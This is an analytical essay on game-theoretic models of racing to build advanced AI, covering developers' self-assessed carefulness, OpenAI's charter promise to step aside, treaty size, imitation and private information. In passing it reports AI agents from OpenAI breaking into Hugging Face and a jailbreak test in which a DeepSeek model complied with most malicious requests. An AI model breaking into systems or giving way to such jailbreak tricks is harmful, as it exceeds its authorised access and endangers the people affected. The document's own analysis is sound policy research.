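| What the developer does | Its expected payoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | −26 | 20% |
| Races, and haste adds no risk | −10.5 | 12.5% |
| Races, and haste adds ten points to both risks | −19.5 | 22.5% |

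The developer still does better by racing than by abstaining, but racing now makes catastrophe more likely than staying out would. The extra 2.5 points of risk lower the developer's expected payoff by 2.25, while its chance of winning instead of losing raises it by 8.75. People outside the race bear the extra risk too, but may get none of the prize.

With these numbers, joining the race reduces the chance of catastrophe only if haste adds less than 7.5 points, but it benefits the developer as long as haste adds less than about 17. Between those two figures, a developer that really is more careful than its rival gains from racing but makes the world less safe.

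### When both think they are the careful one

The rival may reason the same way, putting its own risk at 5% and the first developer's at 20%. They cannot both be right about who is more careful. The rival believes that joining the race lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 12.5%, but if the first developer is right, joining raises it from 5% to 12.5%, even if neither developer rushes.

They may also both be wrong. If both really start at a 20% risk, haste raises it to 30%, and each has an expected payoff of −27 from racing, slightly worse than −26 from abstaining. In this example, racing is better only if the developer's own risk was below 18% before haste. Its case for racing therefore depends on an estimate of its own carefulness, which is probably the number it is least able to judge impartially.

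The same estimate makes an agreement harder to keep. Two developers with a true risk of 20% would be in a coordination game. But if each believes its own risk is 5%, each expects to gain by crossing alone and acts as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would still prefer joint restraint to any outcome in the table, so they have a reason to accept an agreement that each can check.

Beliefs about *L* are different, because both sides can be right. Americans might be badly off in a world dominated by China, and the Chinese in one dominated by America. If *p* is 20% for both and each puts *L* at 30 instead of 10, each must be 62% sure that the other will hold back before restraint is worthwhile, up from 44%. If *L* is only 2, each needs to be 32% sure. Independent safety tests could in principle settle an argument about *p*, but not one about *L*. The two sides can reduce *L* only by making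 defeat less bad for the loser.

### Better us than them

Anthropic was founded partly in answer to the question of who should build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, rather than being a fixed probability, and that a careful company could make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. OpenAI also concluded early on that it had to take part, writing in its charter that it must be at the cutting edge of capabilities because advocating for policy and safety would not be enough. Anthropic later used a related argument when it dropped its promise to pause.

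Amodei's version depends on rivals' risk as well as Anthropic's own *p*. He expects a careful company to lower its rivals' risk by publishing safety methods and by attracting staff and customers whom others then try to win back. He calls this a "race to the top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He admits that leading the field gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds everyone up.

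In the running example, if haste adds ten points to both risks, the careful developer's influence must cut its rival's risk by five points just to bring the chance of catastrophe back to 20%. A larger cut makes the world safer than if the developer had stayed out. Amodei's evidence is that when recruits tell other companies which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies become more interested in it. This suggests that practices spread, but it doesn't show how much they reduce risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

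When the rival is a state, the argument is mostly about *L*. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", or else deprives humanity of its benefits. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists a democratic lead in AI among the company's aims. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also presents the race as one between democracies and authoritarians.

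Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove that limit. The Chinese army is already buying AI to coordinate swarms of drones, and a lead in AI could speed up progress in chips and biotechnology. The paper also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. In a test by an American government centre, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest a higher risk of misuse, but they are weak evidence about which country is more likely to lose control of a system.

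American policy towards China applies the same reasoning. The last three presidential administrations have restricted China's access to advanced chips, though the government has also loosened some of the rules. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic believes that tighter controls and action against copying could secure a 12-to-24-month lead. It warns that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

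This is a better argument than a call to go faster, because slowing a rival can improve a developer's odds of winning without making the developer rush. If chip controls raised the careful developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%, and it felt no need to hurry, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 8% and the developer's expected payoff would be −1.2. But the benefit depends on using the lead to be careful, and a country could use it to get further ahead instead.

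### How well the argument holds up

A company that gains from racing has a motive to think itself careful. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to regulate and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This motive is a reason to want someone else to check the company's estimate of its own carefulness, although it does not make the estimate wrong, and a company in the lead also has more to lose from a slowdown.

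The accidents of 2026 are another reason to doubt any developer that puts its own risk at a quarter of its rival's without strong evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if it had suffered the same failure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, includes Meta among the developers with such incidents, though it considers OpenAI's arguably the most serious. A few break-ins are not enough to estimate *p*.

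Even a careful developer may have created some of the danger it wants to reduce. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, argues that the split led to something like a race towards ever more powerful models. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) likewise suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come later without the two companies' rivalry. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic, and it would still have had Google as a competitor. But if OpenAI would have moved more slowly, it would have posed less risk, and Anthropic would have had to do more good to justify joining the competition.

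Theft and imitation weaken the argument further, because the careful developer's work may reach the careless one. Anthropic reports that Huawei will produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Yet it says Chinese developers are not far behind the best American models, which lead by at least several months. It attributes this partly to "distillation", the training of one model on another's answers. Suppose the careful developer wins the race with a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the rival then copies the system without its safeguards, at a 20% risk. Unless the first system can prevent harm from the second, the combined risk is 24%, higher than the 20% if the careful developer had stayed out of the race. Anthropic proposes making copying harder, which, if it worked, would make coming first protect people for longer.

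Some critics also doubt that a Chinese victory would be so much worse for everyone else. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people and doesn't show that it threatens others. It notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression. This is a fair objection to inferring a foreign threat from censorship at home, but Anthropic also cites China's hacking of foreign companies and governments and its exports of surveillance technology. It is also unclear who the "us" in the argument includes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January Amodei called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. For an ordinary citizen, a victory by a domestic company might therefore have its own *L*.

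Finally, the payoff of −26 for abstaining assumes that the rival will certainly cross. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would test that assumption before acting on it. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. The United States would resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing. He also thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. If so, a careful country that races may not have time to become much safer than its rival, which would shrink the gap between 5% and 20%.

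### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any rival that was about to reach AGI first, provided the rival was both "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

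The promise needs both of its conditions. Suppose OpenAI and a rival are equally careful, each with a 5% risk if only one of them builds and 15% if they race. If losing costs OpenAI 10, stepping aside pays −14 and racing pays −13.5, so OpenAI does slightly better by racing even against a rival as careful as itself. If the rival shares its success so widely that losing costs only 2, stepping aside pays −6.4 and racing pays −10.1. A safety-conscious winner keeps *p* low, and a value-aligned one keeps *L* low. (Other rivals could still keep the pressure up after OpenAI withdrew.)

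There may already be a case for invoking the promise. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it expected transformative AI by 2028, roughly within the charter's two years. But the charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Anthropic may have meant something else by transformative AI. OpenAI could also answer that it is just as close to AGI, or that Anthropic is not value-aligned.

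It is unclear whether OpenAI still stands by the promise. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* repeated it as a way of advancing safety "instead of racing". On April 26, 2026, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles* without mentioning the promise. He expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could mean pausing together, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to helping someone else finish first. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, Altman did not withdraw the charter, and OpenAI's website still carried the original wording two months later.

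OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new corporation would publish its charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

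A duty to publish a principle is weaker than a duty to follow it. Not For Private Gain says that the promise would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. The California agreement requires 21 days' notice of certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control, but not of changes to the charter. Another part of the agreement might help more, because it requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security issues. If stepping aside for a rival counts as a safety decision, the directors could not refuse on the grounds that shareholders would lose money. OpenAI has not publicly explained how broadly it interprets this rule.

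In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that it is still committed to the promise and to describe its preparations for keeping it. Serious preparation would have to settle who judges whether a rival is careful and well-intentioned enough. OpenAI is poorly placed to judge this itself, because a yes would commit it to giving up the race.

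## Count the players and what one of them can undo

Frontier AI has far fewer players than climate policy, so an agreement to hold back needs fewer parties. But any developer able to cross the danger point can undo the restraint of all the others, while few countries could undo a climate treaty alone. In the running example, restraint stops being worthwhile at about ten players, even if each rival is 90% likely to hold back.

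### Five companies and two countries

The five developers that probably had the most computing power at the end of 2025 all belonged to American companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates how much each one used, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Best estimate (millions of H100s) | 90% range |
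|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

Six companies signed the White House's accord on superintelligence in September 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists them as these five developers or their parent companies, plus Nvidia.

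The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to smaller developers, openly released models and systems that choose what people see on social media. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the total by Epoch AI's calculation, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost everything they use.

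Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States and China far ahead of all other countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, but it leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a higher figure, about 2.8 million H100s, from what Chinese companies need. That would be more than any single American developer used at the end of 2025, but many Chinese companies share it.

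The followers are close behind. Many of them publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best of these open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. According to its *Open-weight models*, the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months in October. Britain's AI safety institute had put that gap at four to seven months, Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

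Such gaps can close quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, though these did not necessarily measure hacking. So there are five developers at the frontier, or perhaps ten counting the closest followers.

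### Large emitters and small ones

The United Nations climate convention has many more players. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program counts 198 countries that have joined since 1992. But most of them emit very little. According to EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database, China produced about 30% of the world's greenhouse gases in 2023 and the United States about 11%. The six largest emitters, counting the European Union as one, produced about 63%. By that measure, emissions are at least as concentrated as the use of AI chips.

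A country with 1% of emissions is responsible for about 1% of the climate problem, but a developer's share of computing power doesn't measure its share of AI risk in the same way. A developer that can build a system beyond the danger point matters as much as one with three times its computing power, while one that can't hardly matters at all. The risk therefore depends on how many developers can build such a system, and nobody can count them without knowing where the danger point is.

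The United States will leave the climate convention on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' formal notice to the other parties, *United States of America* (2026). The other parties can continue without it, and their emissions cuts will still reduce warming. But an AI agreement without the United States would cover none of the five leading developers.

### Why climate treaties stay small

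Scott Barrett asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) how many countries would join a treaty that nobody can enforce. Such a treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett found that these treaties attract many members only when cooperation would achieve little.

In a model with 100 identical countries, cutting emissions costs a country 1 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 0.4. A treaty with three members is stable. Each member pays 1 and receives 1.2 from the three cuts, for a net gain of 0.2. If one left, the other two would each receive only 0.8 for a cost of 1, so they would stop cutting and the leaver would lose its gain. A fourth country stays out because joining would cost it 1 and add only 0.4 to its benefit. If all 100 countries cut emissions, each would have a net gain of 39.

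Now suppose each cut is worth only 0.012 to every country. By the same reasoning, the treaty needs 84 members before cutting is worthwhile for them, and all 84 stay. But even if all 100 countries took part, each would gain only 0.2.

Barrett later showed that a known danger point can keep a large treaty from failing. It does so for the same reason that it let students cooperate in the chip game.

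Small treaties are no use for AI restraint. Three countries that cut emissions get some benefit from their own cuts, but three developers that hold back get no protection if a fourth crosses. But nobody can free-ride in the usual way. A developer outside the agreement either holds back, as the members do, or crosses to win the prize and runs the same danger as everyone else.

### Why small groups do better

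Small groups have an advantage in collective-risk games because each player's contribution is more likely to decide the result. In *Risk of Collective Failure Provides an Escape from the Tragedy of the Commons* (2011), Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco modelled a population whose members play the game in groups and tend to copy whoever earns more. Cooperation spread most easily when groups were small, the risk was high and the target was demanding.

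Group size and risk both affect whether a selfish player contributes. In a simple case, contributing costs a fifth of a player's money, half the group must contribute, and each of the other players has a 50% chance of contributing. In a group of six, one player's contribution decides the result 31% of the time. If failure brings a 90% risk of losing everything, contributing saves 28% of the player's money on average, which is more than it costs. In a group of twenty, one contribution decides the result only 18% of the time and saves 16%, so a selfish player keeps the money. A selfish player in the group of six would also keep the money if the risk were 50%.

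Santos and Pacheco suggest that smaller, regional agreements might do more for the climate than global ones. For AI, an agreement among some developers cannot replace one among all of them. But the other conditions for cooperation look favourable, since there are few players, the risk may be high, and the target could hardly be more demanding, because everyone must hold back.

### When everyone must hold back

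When a target needs everyone, each player is decisive only if all the others cooperate. Suppose each rival independently has a 10% chance of crossing, regardless of what anyone else does. With two players, the chance that the only rival holds back is 90%. With five, the chance that all four rivals hold back is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

The last column below applies this to the running example at a 20% risk of catastrophe. One developer wins 10, every other loses 10, and all who cross are equally likely to be first.

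| Players | Chance that all the others hold back | Expected advantage of holding back over crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 8.2 |
| 5 | 66% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 39% | −0.3 |

With nine players, holding back is still slightly better. With ten, a developer does better by crossing, even though each rival is 90% likely to hold back and the developer would hold back too if it were sure they all would.

The ten students in the chip game could have coped with rivals this unreliable. If a willing student played with nine others who each had a 10% chance of giving nothing, no more than two would give nothing in 95% of games. The rest could then make up the shortfall if they knew about it in time.

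With two developers, there is a 90% chance that the one rival holds back. Each rival's chance of crossing would have to fall from 10% to 2.6% for five developers to have the same 90% chance that all rivals hold back, and to 1.2% for ten. That chance also falls over time. If the 10% is an annual chance, a single rival has a 59% chance of holding back for five years, and four rivals have a 12% chance of all doing so.

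These figures may be too pessimistic, because rivals' decisions are probably not independent. An accident that frightens one developer is likely to frighten the others. In the extreme case, where the rivals either all hold back or all cross, the chance that they all hold back stays at 90% however many there are. But a developer that sees a rival cross has less reason to hold back, so one crossing can also lead to others.

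Under ideal conditions, the number of players might not matter. In their July paper, Fudenberg and Koh note that one of their results for two firms extends to any number. Once the danger is great enough, a firm that stops knows the others will see it, each of those firms knows the same about the rest, and the last firm left prefers to stop too. The argument requires every firm to see every stop and reason this way, so it fails if even one firm would never stop.

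### How more firms speed up the race

Adding rivals may also make each one more reckless. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and there is a higher risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives.

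They also find a critical market size above which a firm expects to lose from AGI rather than gain, but races anyway, much like the countries in Tan's suicide region. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, quotes one of them, Wioletta Dziuda, as saying that firms do this "because other firms are racing."

In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources can make the race safer when the number of firms is below the critical size, but make it more dangerous when the number is above it.

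A much simpler race, made up here for illustration, behaves the same way. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and its risk of causing a catastrophe if it finishes first equals the share it spends on speed, so a firm that spends 5% on speed has a 5% risk. If there is no catastrophe, the first to finish gains 10 and the others gain nothing. If there is one, every firm loses 90. If the firms spent everything on speed, one of them would reach AGI in a year on average. The firms discount future payoffs at 5% a year.

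| Firms sharing the resources | What each expects when AGI arrives | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if total resources double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.3 | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| 2 | +0.3 | 4.92% | 4.88% |
| 5 | −3.5 | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| 10 | −4.8 | 6.3% | 7.0% |

The critical size here is between two and three firms. Doubling the resources brings AGI closer. This makes staying in the race more valuable for a firm that expects to gain from AGI, so it has more to lose by finishing carelessly. A firm that expects to lose from AGI faces that loss sooner and can come out ahead only by winning, so it takes more risks to go faster.

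This complicates proposals to limit computing power. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for safety as well as new capability. The model also gives some reason to add a player, if it is a public project that puts safety before speed and leads private firms to be more careful. When safety requires unanimity, an extra player can only make things worse unless it changes how the others behave.

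Gan also finds that more firms mean more risk, but for a different reason. Each added lab brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. Gan starts from a scenario in which three labs race through the last stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the chance falls to 53% with two labs and rises to 81% with four or five.

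The increase comes from what each lab demands before it will slow down. A lab in a group of *N* accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total danger by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *r* is how much labs discount the future each month, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from, even though *π* shrinks a little. In Gan's example, the requirement is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Under a single rule for the whole industry, a reduction of only 0.25% would be enough to justify the month.

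Gan assumes that the industry's total danger does not depend on the number of labs, as long as every lab devotes the same share of its computing power to research. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises with each added lab, from one lab to five.

### What a two-player model leaves out

Many models of the AI race, including the running example, have two players. Fudenberg and Koh describe two firms and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Using two players is reasonable for a first look, but it makes it easier for restraint to spread.

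In Gan's model, a slowdown spreads more easily when there are fewer labs. If one of *N* labs slows down slightly, the others also slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab keeps without winning. Otherwise they speed up. With two labs, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times what a lab keeps without winning, and with five, more than fifteen times. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model a credible promise to go slowly leads competitors to slow down too.

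Punishment is also easier to target with two players. If one of two countries breaks an agreement, the other can speed up in response, and only the cheat suffers. Among five developers, one that speeds up to punish a cheat also harms the three that kept their word.

A two-player model also has to represent either companies or governments. Abraham and colleagues treat each country as one player, while Gan models companies in one country and leaves out foreign rivals. In reality, companies compete inside countries that compete with each other. Political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiations as two-level games, in which any deal abroad must also be acceptable at home.

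Governments could make it much more likely that all rivals hold back. Suppose five American and five Chinese companies relied on voluntary promises, and each had a 90% chance of holding back. Each company would have nine rivals to worry about, and the chance that all nine held back would be 39%. If each government bound its own companies by law, the US government would have to worry only about the Chinese government, which would have the same 90% chance of holding back. That assumes perfect enforcement. If each of the five Chinese companies still had a 2% chance of evading the law, the 90% would fall to 81%.

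Combining the companies into two players also changes what the players want. A government may care more than a company about military advantage, or less about being first to AGI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want to put AI to use. If so, Beijing may lose little by restraining its companies. But a company such as Moonshot could still cross without its government intending it.

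### Newcomers

The number of players can also grow during an agreement. A country that joins the world economy adds its own emissions gradually, but a developer that catches up with the frontier becomes another player that can undo everyone else's restraint.

Most would-be entrants lack computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Reproducing published or leaked ideas helps companies with less computing power compete. Academics, for example, came close to rebuilding Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But the leaders can copy ideas too, so copying doesn't close a tenfold gap in computing power.

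Distillation favours the follower more clearly. Training on a stronger model's answers might cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, though Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and doubts the saving reaches tenfold. It also takes little data, since about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) were enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But very small models lose much of the ability, and a developer can withhold its best model from the public.

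Stealing a finished model's weights would be faster still, because the thief would get all the model's abilities at once and need only enough computing power to run it. Publishing the weights gives everyone the same access, and nobody can recall the copies later, even by agreement.

Imitation eases the race by shortening the winner's lead, which makes the prize smaller, but intensifies it by adding players. Gan finds that if all labs published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because nobody could get ahead. That result holds for a fixed group of labs and doesn't account for foreign rivals, who would read the same findings.

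Followers also cannot pass the leaders by imitation alone. If the leaders stopped short of the danger point, others could catch up by copying them but would need their own research and computing power to go further. The world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' current computing power would match their current level in about two years, or in about one if distillation cut its computing needs by two-thirds. Export controls might hold Chinese companies to a slower pace. Unless something kept newcomers from getting chips, an agreement among today's five developers would need new members within a year or two.

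## Specify what each side knows

When the danger point was uncertain, none of the Magdeburg students knew where it was, but they all knew the odds on the wheel, the payoffs and the price of a chip. AI developers, by contrast, each know more than their rivals about their own capability, safety work and unreleased models, though they may misjudge all three. Economists call this private information. Disclosing it can ease or intensify a race, depending on which facts come out and how close the rivals are.

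### Shared ignorance and private knowledge

Climate policy involves private information too. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace wars, climate disaster and other shared harms partly to what the players don't know about each other's costs, intentions and capabilities. A government knows better than others what closing its coal mines would cost, and may exaggerate the cost to get an easier target. In the chip game, a student who secretly stood to lose only €5 in a catastrophe would have done best to give nothing, while the other nine counted on that student for fifteen chips.

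A country can't easily hide its emissions, so others find out within a few years if it breaks a promise. But an AI developer can run a finished model internally for months without any outward sign, which can keep its rivals from learning what they most need to know.

Uncertainty about rivals also affects behaviour differently from uncertainty about the danger point. When the students were unsure of the danger point, they stopped buying costly chips because no single chip was decisive any more. A developer that doesn't know how far its rivals have got is unsure how much it would gain by rushing. It might see little point in cutting corners, or it might assume the worst and cut every corner it can.

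### Who wins, and how safely

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the earliest models of an AI race, compares outcomes when teams know more or less about each other. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from 0 to *µ*, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because taking care slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works rather than causing a disaster.

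Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, for a score of 0.7. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.9. The world then faces a 70% chance of disaster, compared with 20% if the more capable team had won.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 in a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

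Consider two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2.

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning by half a point. It would also add one point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it would gain nothing.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that number. A team with a capability of 0.4 is 20% safe, and one with 1.6 is 80% safe. The weak team takes more risk because the risk matters only if it wins, which is unlikely. The overall chance of disaster is 33%.
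- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The second team would give up all its safety to win, so the leader must be able to beat a rival that takes no precautions. With a lead of 0.1, it is only 10% safe. The overall chance of disaster is 42%.

So the teams become more dangerous as they learn more. The paper's formulas give the following risks for other cases.

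| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*µ*) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and it can also reverse the effect of openness. In the third row, for example, capabilities differ so little that cutting corners largely decides who wins, and teams that know only their own capability take more risk than teams that know everyone's.

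More teams usually mean more danger, but not always. If *µ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The safest condition is also the least realistic today. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A developer in 2026 has a much better idea of what it can achieve with its resources. Every team in the model also has to enter the race and chooses only how much care to take, so the model can't show whether openness would help developers agree to stop.

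### Close rivals and distant ones

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption in a race between two states and find that openness often makes the race safer. In their model, a lead only improves a state's odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a number, *m*, which they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52.5% of the time if *m* is 1, about 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50.

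Revealing capabilities can reduce or intensify competition, depending on how close the states are. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. States that learn they are close take less care over safety, because a little extra speed could decide the race. The first effect is larger when a small lead isn't decisive.

In their main example, with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and riskier when *m* is above 6. But the difference nearly disappears in the extreme case where any lead is decisive. For the same values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for that case give a risk of about 49% under both conditions. So the example gives more reason to expect openness to help in an uncertain race than to hurt in a decisive one.

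The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Each side then benefits from the other's precautions and has less reason to take its own. Emery and colleagues compare this to cutting carbon emissions, where everyone is tempted to leave the work to others.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up the race. The American air force already believed it was far behind, and the country instead built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and had assembled six weapons by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

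They contrast the missile race, where the Soviet Union boasted without proof, with the space race, where everyone could see that it had launched the satellite Sputnik, four months before the United States launched its own. In their account, a large but unproven lead set off the first race and a small, visible lead set off the second. But both races began in the same months between the same two countries, and a Soviet intercontinental missile carried Sputnik into orbit. American planners were probably reacting to both at once, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

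Emery and colleagues suggest that a small lead in AI would be more decisive if developers can reach very powerful AI by adding computing power to known methods, because the developer with more computing power can then expect to get there first. If developers still need new ideas, a laggard might get lucky and find them first.

### A rival who may be an optimist

A developer may also be unsure what its rival believes about the danger. In the running example, a cautious developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and would hold back if it were sure its rival would too. An optimistic developer puts the risk at 5% and crosses whatever its rival does.

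Let *q* be the chance that the rival is an optimist, and suppose a cautious rival would hold back. A cautious developer then expects

- −26*q* if it holds back
- −10(1 − *q*) − 18*q* if it crosses.

Holding back is better if *q* is below 5/9, or about 56%. This is equivalent to the earlier requirement that a developer be at least 44% sure of its rival. So a cautious developer can tolerate a good deal of doubt, at least with only one rival.

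A cautious developer also has to consider what its rival thinks of it. Suppose it thinks there is only a 30% chance that the rival is an optimist, but a 40% chance that a cautious rival would mistake it for an optimist and cross out of fear. The total chance that the rival crosses is then 30% plus 40% of the remaining 70%, or 58%. That is above 5/9, so the developer crosses. Two cautious developers could end up racing because each doubts that the other knows it is cautious.

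In this example, revealing the developers' beliefs to each other never raises the risk of catastrophe and can lower it, whereas revealing their capabilities can raise it. Suppose each developer has a 60% chance of being an optimist. Without knowing each other's beliefs, cautious developers cross too, and the risk is 20% for every pair. If cautious developers could recognise each other, the 16% of pairs in which both are cautious could hold back, and the average risk would fall to 16.8%. If the chance of an optimist were below 5/9, cautious developers would already hold back, so the knowledge would leave the risk unchanged.

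An optimistic developer gains by pretending to be cautious. It estimates its payoff as +5 if its rival holds back and −4.5 if both cross, so fooling a cautious rival is worth 9.5. Both types of developer would therefore say they were worried about the danger and intended to wait.

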